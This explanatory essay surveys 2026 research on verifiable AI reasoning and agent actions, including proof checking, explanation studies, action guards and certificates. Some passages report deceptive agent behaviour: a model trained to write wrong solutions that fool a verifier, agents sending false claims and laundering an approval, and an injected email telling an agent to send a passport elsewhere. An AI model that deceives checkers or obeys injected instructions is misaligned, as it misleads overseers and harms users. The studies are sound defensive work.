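Some certificates are too long for the recipient to check, like the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that overwhelmed Kevin Buzzard's computer. A succinct cryptographic proof is a short piece of data that lets the recipient verify the result of a long computation without repeating it. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes using such proofs for AI agents.

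The method first turns logic into arithmetic. A statement gets the value 0 if it is true and a positive number if it is false:

- "t equals u" becomes (t − u)².
- "A and B" becomes the sum of their values, which is 0 only if both are 0.
- "A or B" becomes the product of their values, which is 0 if either is 0.

One of Gabbay's examples is the calculation of 2² by repeated multiplication. A table records the steps.

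| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Result | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Earlier column used | 1 (ignored) | 1 | 2 |

Each column must either be a starting case, with exponent 0 and result 1, or follow from the column it points to. Column 3 isn't a starting case, so the first condition has the value (2 − 0)² + (4 − 1)² = 13. It does follow from column 2, because the base is the same, the exponent is one higher and the result is 2 × 2, so the second condition has the value 0. The product of the two values is 13 × 0 = 0, so the column passes. If someone changes the 4 to a 5, the values become 20 and 1, their product is 20, and the column fails.

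A table can also fail when its results are true. If it contains only the column for 2² = 4, the pointer leads to a column that isn't there, so the derivation is missing.

A real computation would need an enormous table. Cryptographic software can produce a short proof that a table with total value 0 exists, and the recipient checks that proof instead of the table. A false proof is very unlikely to pass.

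Someone still has to produce the proof, which usually takes far more computing than the original calculation. Gabbay leaves measuring this overhead to future work. He also acknowledges that these certificates don't close the formalisation gap, and that the software translating the condition into arithmetic could have bugs.

These proofs can also keep data private. A hospital could prove to an insurer that a dose followed the label's rule without revealing the patient's eGFR. But the proof alone would show only that some eGFR fits the dose, so the hospital would also have to tie the hidden number to a record signed by the lab.

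### Models as checkers

Only a person or another language model can check a justification written in ordinary prose. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) tested whether models that judge a proof correctly can also justify their verdict.

Researchers gave 24 models 200 short proofs, 103 of them correct. Each step of a proof replaces part of an expression using a stated equation. For example, if f(x) = g(x), then h(f(a)) can become h(g(a)). To justify accepting a proof, a model had to list every replacement, its exact position and the equation that allowed it. To justify rejecting one, it had to identify the first wrong step and state what should have been there. A program scored the answers.

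| Model | Right verdict | Right verdict, with correct proofs fully explained | Right verdict, with every proof fully explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 93% | 93% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 82% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98% | 76% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 74% | 71% |
| o3 | 88% | 69% | 58% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 6% | 2% |

Claude Opus 4.5 gave the most correct verdicts, but more than a quarter of them came with a faulty justification. Its score falls from 99% to 74% when the justification must also be right. That difference is 50 proofs, all of them correct, so the model failed to explain about half of the correct proofs it was given.

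Many of these faults are less serious than they sound. The most common was giving the wrong position for a replacement, and a model that does this may still have the right equation and the right replacement. Gemini 3 Pro made this mistake 175 times in the 102 correct proofs it accepted, while GPT-5.2 made it only eight times in 98. The newer Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better than Gemini 3 Pro, and models released since then may have closed most of the gap.

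Even so, a hospital that has one model check another's work shouldn't treat the checker's explanation as confirmation of its verdict. Arkoudas and Batzoglou also found that models often write proofs with faulty steps that they reject when shown those steps alone. This suggests that it is worth asking a model to check single steps, even ones it wrote itself.

### When explanations help people

People have less time to check answers than programs do. Researchers studied how people use AI explanations well before chatbots became common. The results seemed contradictory until Fok and Weld proposed that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it makes the answer easy to verify. They argue that, for this purpose, it is largely irrelevant whether the explanation faithfully describes the AI's reasoning.

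One paper lists 29 experiments and reports whether people using an AI system and its explanations did better than both people alone and the system alone. In 24 of the experiments, the explanations didn't let people verify the AI's answer. Most of these explanations showed which factors had weighed most in a prediction, such as whether a defendant would reoffend. In 21 of the 24, people using the system and its explanations did no better. In the other three they did better, but they also did better when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. In the remaining five experiments, the explanations did let people verify the answer, and people using them did better every time.

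The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves after the results were known. A stricter test would sort the explanations beforehand.

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) report one of the five successes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain by being right. In their first experiment, 340 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI system suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Half of the participants also saw the AI's route highlighted, and when the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

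The highlighted route made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit on small and medium mazes, but it made them do so less often on the largest, a 50 × 50 grid. Small mazes are easy to solve without help, so the route saves little effort there.

Further experiments varied the effort of checking and the reward for correct answers. Written directions such as "left, up, right" were no better than giving no explanation, although they contained the same route. When the highlighting turned blue after passing through a wall, nobody accepted a wrong exit, but only 15 people saw this version. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

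The same leaves and steps in a justification object can therefore be useful or useless, depending on how they are displayed. A pointer that opens the sitagliptin label at the right line is more useful than a reference to the whole document. But these mazes were a favourable case, because every wrong answer came with a visible mistake. A language model can give a wrong answer with an explanation that looks right to the reader.

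### Reasons that raise trust in wrong answers

Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested such explanations in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). In a preregistered experiment, 308 people each answered eight yes-or-no factual questions with help from an AI system that was wrong half the time. Each of the system's answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither.

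| The answer came with | People agreed when it was right | People agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The figures for wrong answers are high partly because the researchers deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong, so the comparison between rows is more informative. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, whereas sources raised it for right answers and lowered it for wrong ones. This fits Fok and Weld's argument, since readers can check a source.

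However, most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a link. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked reached the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links and ignored them. People who clicked may have been more careful in general, so the links may not account for the whole difference. The links in this experiment were also better than many of the citations AI products supply, because they led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages.

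Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves, so readers could refute them without clicking on anything. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People still agreed with the answers in these three cases 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers whose explanations were consistent.

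Reasons can also lead people to neglect what they know. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) had 752 people play hiring managers. They made an initial decision about each candidate, saw an AI recommendation and then made a final decision. In the second half, they also received a score for how well the candidate's personality fitted the job. The researchers told them the AI didn't have this score.

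In the second half, people agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they saw none of its reasoning, 81.3% when they saw a short version, and 81.7% when they saw a long version. The extra score improved the accuracy of their decisions by 18.2 percentage points without the reasoning, but by only 15.0 points with the long version. These effects are modest, and people in every group still benefited from the score. But a doctor who knows something that isn't in the patient's file is in the same position as these participants, and seeing the AI's reasons may make the doctor slightly less likely to act on that knowledge.

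The participants in both experiments had some way to judge the answers. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who mostly had none. They gave 125 high-school graduates science and mathematics problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from the model DeepSeek R1. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong. Each of the five groups of 25 saw a different kind of explanation.

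| The answer came with | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An argument that it was right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that the model's reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures support this only for one-sided arguments. Seeing the full reasoning made people more likely to accept right answers and no more likely to accept wrong ones. Overall, people who saw the full reasoning judged as accurately as those who saw both sides (60.4%).

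People who saw arguments for and against did best on wrong answers. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the seven-point difference could easily be chance.

Participants also said that 83% of the one-sided arguments helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, even though a different model had written those arguments afterwards. They said the same of only 56.5% of the texts containing R1's own reasoning. Readers' impressions are therefore a poor test of faithfulness. They are also a poor test of soundness, because people who found R1's reasoning helpful accepted 87% of its answers, though only half were right. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) similarly finds that people's trust in a model depends mainly on whether they agree with its verdict, even when its reasoning is flawed.

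### Training models to be easier to check

Developers can also train models to write reasons that are easier to check. In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI studied this with school mathematics problems and found that rewarding a model only for right answers can make its solutions harder for people to follow.

They then trained two models against each other. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was right. A stronger model learned to write correct solutions that the verifier accepted and, in a second role, wrong solutions that fooled it. As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging solutions from the first role but worse at judging those from the second. A model that learns what convinces a checker can therefore also use that knowledge to mislead.

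The model trained to make its answers easier to check was less accurate than one trained only to get answers right, a loss known as the legibility tax. Later work cited by Palod and colleagues suggests that the two aims conflict because a model's reasoning text can lead it to correct answers without making sense to a reader.

One way to avoid losing accuracy is to leave the strong model unchanged and have a second model rewrite its finished solution for the checker. But the second model would write its version after the fact, so that version might not be faithful to the strong model's reasoning.

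### Verified without being understood

A checker can confirm that a result is right without anyone understanding it. This has become a practical problem for STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Its programme committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI tools have made it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding the problem or why anyone studies it. People who solve problems this way probably couldn't answer basic questions about their own papers.

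The conference therefore introduced several experimental rules. Each author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, to make authors accountable for their work. Authors and reviewers may use language models, and reviewers may use them to help check that a result is correct.

Each paper also needs a video of an author explaining it. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* ask for 20 to 30 minutes on the problem, the main ideas of the proof and the difficulties the authors overcame. An author must appear in the video and give the talk personally, though AI may help with the slides. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits, so a correct, fully checked proof could be turned down because its author can't explain it.

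This makes sense for a conference, where people come to learn ideas they can use in their own work. A hospital checking a routine dose has less need for understanding, but it matters when the pharmacist meets a case the label doesn't cover.

The videos themselves take time to check. STOC's public list for 2027 has 1,665 submissions, compared with about 800 for each of the two previous conferences. At 20 to 30 minutes each, 1,665 videos would take 555 to 833 hours to watch. The instructions don't require reviewers to watch them.

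## What an agent should attach to an action

People usually have an opportunity to correct an AI system's claim before anyone acts on it. An AI agent that sends orders to the pharmacy, submits forms or makes payments can act without that opportunity, so someone or something has to check its reasons before the action goes through.

Suppose the hospital lets an agent order drugs. On Friday it orders 50 mg of sitagliptin a day and attaches Tuesday's lab record, with an eGFR of 38, and the dosing rule from the label. The record and the rule are both true and the dose follows from them, but the order could still be wrong. The lab may have measured a new eGFR of 53 on Thursday. The doctor may have allowed the agent to prepare orders but not to send them. Or the order may add a prescription without cancelling the old one for 100 mg, so that the patient gets 150 mg a day.

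A justification for an action needs a true claim, current evidence, the authority to act, and a statement of what the action will change.

### A passed check and an edited form

*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) turns these requirements into formal conditions, using the example of an app that helps a woman called Oma renew her British passport. The title comes from Magritte's painting of a pipe, which is only an image of one. Similarly, a message saying that a form is ready doesn't make the form ready or give permission to submit it.

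Oma chooses the UK renewal route, one service checks her photo, another checks the form, and she confirms the draft. The draft passes a readiness check, and the agent marks it as ready. Then Oma edits a required field. The "passed" message is still in the agent's context and is still true of the first draft, but it isn't evidence about the edited draft. Doyle's program, which withdraws beliefs that have lost their support, wouldn't help because nobody holds a false belief.

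To catch this, the app needs a log that shows which draft each check was for. Alglave and Cousot give every event in the log 13 fields.

| Field | What it records | When the agent marks the first draft ready |
|---|---|---|
| Name | the type of event | readiness check |
| Actor | who started it | the app's agent |
| Producer | who or what returned the message | the readiness service |
| Message | the result | "passed" |
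| Kind | read, write, check, permission and so on | write |
| Resource | what the event concerns | the first draft |
| Context | the messages the producer worked from | results for the photo, form and confirmation, and a stored scan |
| Sources | the documents behind it | official guidance, photo, form, confirmation |
| Witness | the evidence it cites | the chosen route, both checks, Oma's confirmation |
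| Authority | permissions | empty, because Oma's confirmation is already in the log |
| Observation | what the producer saw of the outside world | nothing |
| Actuation | the change it requests | mark the draft as ready |
| Time | when it happened | 5 |

The conditions for relying on a claim refer to three bodies of knowledge: what the app's designers accept as true about passport renewal, what follows from the documents in use, and what the agent has in its context. Each can support a claim, its negation, both or neither. The app may rely on a claim only if all of these hold:

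- The message actually asserts the claim. It isn't enough that the message could mean it.
- The context supports the message and not its negation.
- The designers' accepted knowledge supports the claim and not its negation.
- The documents support the stored item that the message stands for, and not its negation.
- That item supports this particular claim.

The last condition deals with lost detail. The app stores scans of the old passport as thumbnails, and a clear scan and a blurred one can produce the same thumbnail. So the thumbnail shows that the app received a scan, but not that the passport's digits are legible.

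Before the agent acts, a guard runs five checks on the proposed event:

- Validity: the event's own message asserts only reliable claims.
- Required claims: the agent has a reliable message for every claim that the app's policy demands at this point.
- Evidence: every citation leads to a real event in the log, and no later event has made it stale.
- Authority: the log contains every permission the action needs.
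- Effect: the new state is what the requested change produces, and the policy permits that change.

The first draft passes all five. After the edit, the agent tries to mark the second draft as ready and cites the same four events. Only the effect check passes. The form check is stale, nobody has checked or confirmed the second draft, and no reliable message supports the claim that it is ready.

The guard also works when a language model gives different answers to the same input. In the example, given the same context, the model may report that the first draft is ready or that the second one is. The guard accepts the first report and rejects the second, and its check does not depend on why the model produced either.

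### What the guard can see

Now suppose Oma edits the form just before the readiness check and nothing records the edit. The log is the same as if she hadn't edited the form, and the readiness service doesn't observe the outside world. The guard must therefore give the same answer whether or not the first draft is still current, even though marking that draft as ready is right only if it is current.

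Alglave and Cousot prove in general that a guard can accept exactly the acceptable cases if and only if no two possible situations that look the same to it require different decisions. If two such situations exist, the guard treats them alike and gets one of them wrong. If none exist, all the situations that look the same to the guard have the same correct decision, and the guard can give it.

When the condition fails, the most permissive safe guard accepts an action only if it would be acceptable in every situation consistent with the guard's observations. It will reject some good actions, and it can't always provide a reason, because the reason must be true in all of those situations.

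In practice, the result means that more reasoning about the same log can't reveal an unrecorded edit, but adding a service that detects edits can. Similarly, if a nurse has given a patient a tablet and not yet charted it, an agent that reads only the chart can't detect the dose, however capable it is. A barcode scanner at the bedside would help more than a better model. Choosing the smallest sufficient set of such services can be slow, because the problem is NP-complete.

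Alglave and Cousot also wrote a program library for these checks and tested it on invented cases, without a live model. In one pair of cases, the app exported a form as a PDF, once from the confirmed draft and once after an edit. Both exports passed the checks of permissions and the log's accuracy, but the full set stopped the edited one. In another test, the full set accepted three valid cases and rejected five invalid ones. It still rejected all five when the researchers dropped any one of the five checks above, so the test doesn't show that each check is necessary. A decision typically took less than a tenth of a millisecond.

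The designers still have to supply the accepted knowledge, the meaning of each message and the policy. If they forget to specify that editing the form invalidates Oma's confirmation, the guard will accept the old confirmation.

### Records of events and proofs about rules

Three other proposals from 2026 build on the idea of proof-carrying code, but each attaches something different. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) attaches signed log records to the claims that one agent sends to another. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) puts the action, its approvals and the data for replaying the decision into one certificate. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) requires a formal proof with every tool call, and is the only one of the three that uses proofs in the mathematical sense.

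| Proposal | What accompanies the action | What a successful check shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosh | signed log records, and permissions that trace back to a person | the events happened, and the permission covers the request | whether a later event undid them |
| Ciliberto and colleagues | a Lean proof about the call | the call keeps the agreed conditions, if the tools behave as described | whether the conditions and descriptions are right |
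| Wang | a certificate with the action, approvals and replay data | the record is intact and recomputing the decision gives the same result | whether the action was a good one |

In Ghosh's example, one agent asks another for a $120 refund, claiming that Alice approved refunds of up to $200 for the order and that the refund software passed its tests. A digital signature would show who sent the message, but the receiver doesn't know whether to trust the sender. In PCM, a service that the sending agent can't control logs the agent's tool calls and signs its messages. The agent attaches the relevant records, and the receiver marks each claim as proven, unproven or failed. The receiver never marks a claim as proven on the agent's word alone, which guards against semantic laundering.

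Records must be linked to claims carefully because agents name their own calls. An agent could name a request to read a file "refund-81-approved", get Alice to approve it, and present her approval as permission for a refund. An early draft of PCM accepted this. The current version also requires the request Alice answered and the record of what the call was. An agent can narrow a permission when passing it to another agent, but cannot widen it.

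Ghosh tested PCM on 926 messages, 712 of them lies. PCM accepted ten of the lies, rejected 626 and marked 76 as unproven. A receiver using plain A2A, Google's protocol for messages between agents, does not make these checks and accepted all 712. All ten lies that PCM accepted relied on stale evidence. In five, the sender cited a test pass from before a code change that made the tests fail. In the other five, the sender cited an old version of a file that the agent had since overwritten.

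This is Oma's problem again, because a claim in PCM means that something happened, not that it still holds. Ghosh acknowledges this limit. PCM accepted a quarter of the 40 lies that involved stale proofs, so its overall error rate of 1.4% depends on how many of the 712 lies were of that kind. A receiver can reduce the risk by rejecting old evidence, but a test result from a minute ago is also stale if the code has changed since.

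Wang uses "proof" to mean a record that someone can replay. This record, called a certificate, identifies who requested the action, which account the agent used and where any data went. It also records whether an approval step could have stopped the action, because some software only reports what an agent has already done instead of waiting for a person's answer. The system also issues certificates for actions it blocks. In Wang's test, the system chose the right response, such as allowing an action or asking for approval, in all 96 cases. But Wang, who works at Ond Holdings, withheld the cases and the exact rules, so outsiders can't check the result.

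An action can be bad even when the record of it is perfect. For example, if an agent deletes the wrong folder with a manager's approval, the certificate will show exactly who approved the deletion and when. Ciliberto and colleagues aim to stop such actions before they happen.

In their example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The contract has three conditions: the agent may commit at most €2,000, including fees; it may send the passport only to the consulate; and every hotel it books must have a rating of at least 7. A program called the Airlock controls the agent's access to the tools. Before each call, the Airlock generates a statement that the conditions will hold whatever the tool returns. The agent must prove this statement in Lean, and the Airlock runs the call only if the proof is correct.

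The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The Airlock blocks the booking because the agent can't prove that it is allowed. The hotel has no rating at first, and when the agent requests one, it is a 5. The agent then books a hotel rated 8 for €900. Later, an email tells the agent to send the passport to a strange address, and the Airlock blocks that call too, without having to recognise the email as an attack. The agent can't collect its €300 fee until it proves that it has booked all three nights and that the visa has been granted. The contract also protects the agency, because the Airlock then pays the fee without asking the family.

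Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the conditions hold for any agent, even a malicious one, as long as their other assumptions are true. The family must trust the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the tool descriptions. If the booking tool's description leaves out a tourist tax, the trip can cost more than €2,000 even if every proof is valid. The hotel ratings come from an AI model that both sides chose in advance, and the contract treats those ratings as true. The proof therefore shows that the recorded rating is at least 7, but the hotel may still be bad.

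Showing that an action is allowed takes both a record of events and a proof that the action follows the rules. To prove that a €900 booking fits the budget, the agent needs a correct record of what it has already spent. If a record shows that Alice approved refunds of up to $200, someone still has to compare the amounts and check that the approval hasn't expired before allowing a $120 refund. For the Friday drug order, the hospital would want a log showing the latest eGFR and the doctor's permission, and a proof that the patient's total daily dose after the order will be 50 mg.

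### What incomplete rules let through

In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, Koomullil (2026) tested how effectively rule checks stop unsafe actions. Koomullil works for a company, Ascendr, and designed the framework being tested. An agent based on GPT-5 did five file-management tasks in a sandbox, using tools to read, move and delete files. Each tool had preconditions, such as that the file is inside the sandbox, belongs to the user, or is old enough to delete. One task also allowed at most five deletions.

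The original plan was to trick the agent with malicious instructions, but GPT-5 ignored more than 95% of them in a preliminary test, so Koomullil inserted 18 unsafe proposals directly. This tests the gate but doesn't show how often a real agent would make such proposals.

| Set-up | Unsafe proposals blocked (of 18) | Legitimate deletions and similar actions blocked (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0 | 0 |
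| List of forbidden commands | 5 (28%) | 0 |
| Checked preconditions | 12 (67%) | 0 |

The preconditions did much better than the list, though 18 proposals is a small sample and Koomullil wrote them by hand. The result also fell well short of the 95% target Koomullil had set beforehand.

None of the six misses was a failure of the checker, because every action that got through satisfied every rule that applied to it. Five were deletions in a series of six, and the gate blocked only the sixth because the limit was five. The other was an attempt to move a recently changed file, which passed because the rule for moving files had no condition on their age.

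Koomullil argues that the five deletions shouldn't count as misses, because they broke no rule. Without them, the gate blocked 12 of 13. But a limit on the number of deletions only crudely reflects what a user cares about, because it applies equally to five temporary files and the only five copies of a thesis. Whether those deletions were unsafe depends on what was in the files, and no rule covered that.

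Koomullil also argues that the log of missed attacks shows exactly which rules to extend. That worked here because the researcher already knew which proposals were unsafe. In ordinary use, an unsafe action that satisfies every rule looks the same in the log as a safe one, so someone has to notice the damage before the log can be used to find the rules that need extending.

The missed move supports Ciliberto and colleagues' argument that it is easier to state what must stay true than to list every situation in which each tool could do harm. A condition requiring recently changed files to stay where they are would have covered both moving and deleting them. Someone still has to think of that condition, but only once rather than for every tool.

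### Reasons that the law already requires

The law already requires some organisations to give reasons for decisions to the people affected, usually after the decision is made. These duties don't cover most of what agents do, such as booking a hotel.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. That person can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved and can contest the decision. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice clarified the right to information in the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case, in which a phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The customer is entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A formula alone doesn't meet this requirement,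 but an explanation of how different data would have changed the result may. Karvonen and colleagues' method of editing prompts produces this kind of information. If a company claims that the details are trade secrets, it must give them to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers certain high-risk uses listed in the Act, including credit scoring and hiring. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review. The right may therefore have little practical effect before the end of 2027.

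In the United States, a lender that refuses credit to a consumer must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, but the lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

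These rules require more clearly that reasons be faithful than that they be checkable. None of them requires a record that would let the person retrace every step from the data to the decision. People can check some of the data behind a decision. The GDPR lets them see and correct their data, and Americans refused credit because of a credit report can get a free copy and dispute errors in it. An applicant refused for "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" can check the income figure, but not what income the lender required or whether it held other applicants to the same standard.
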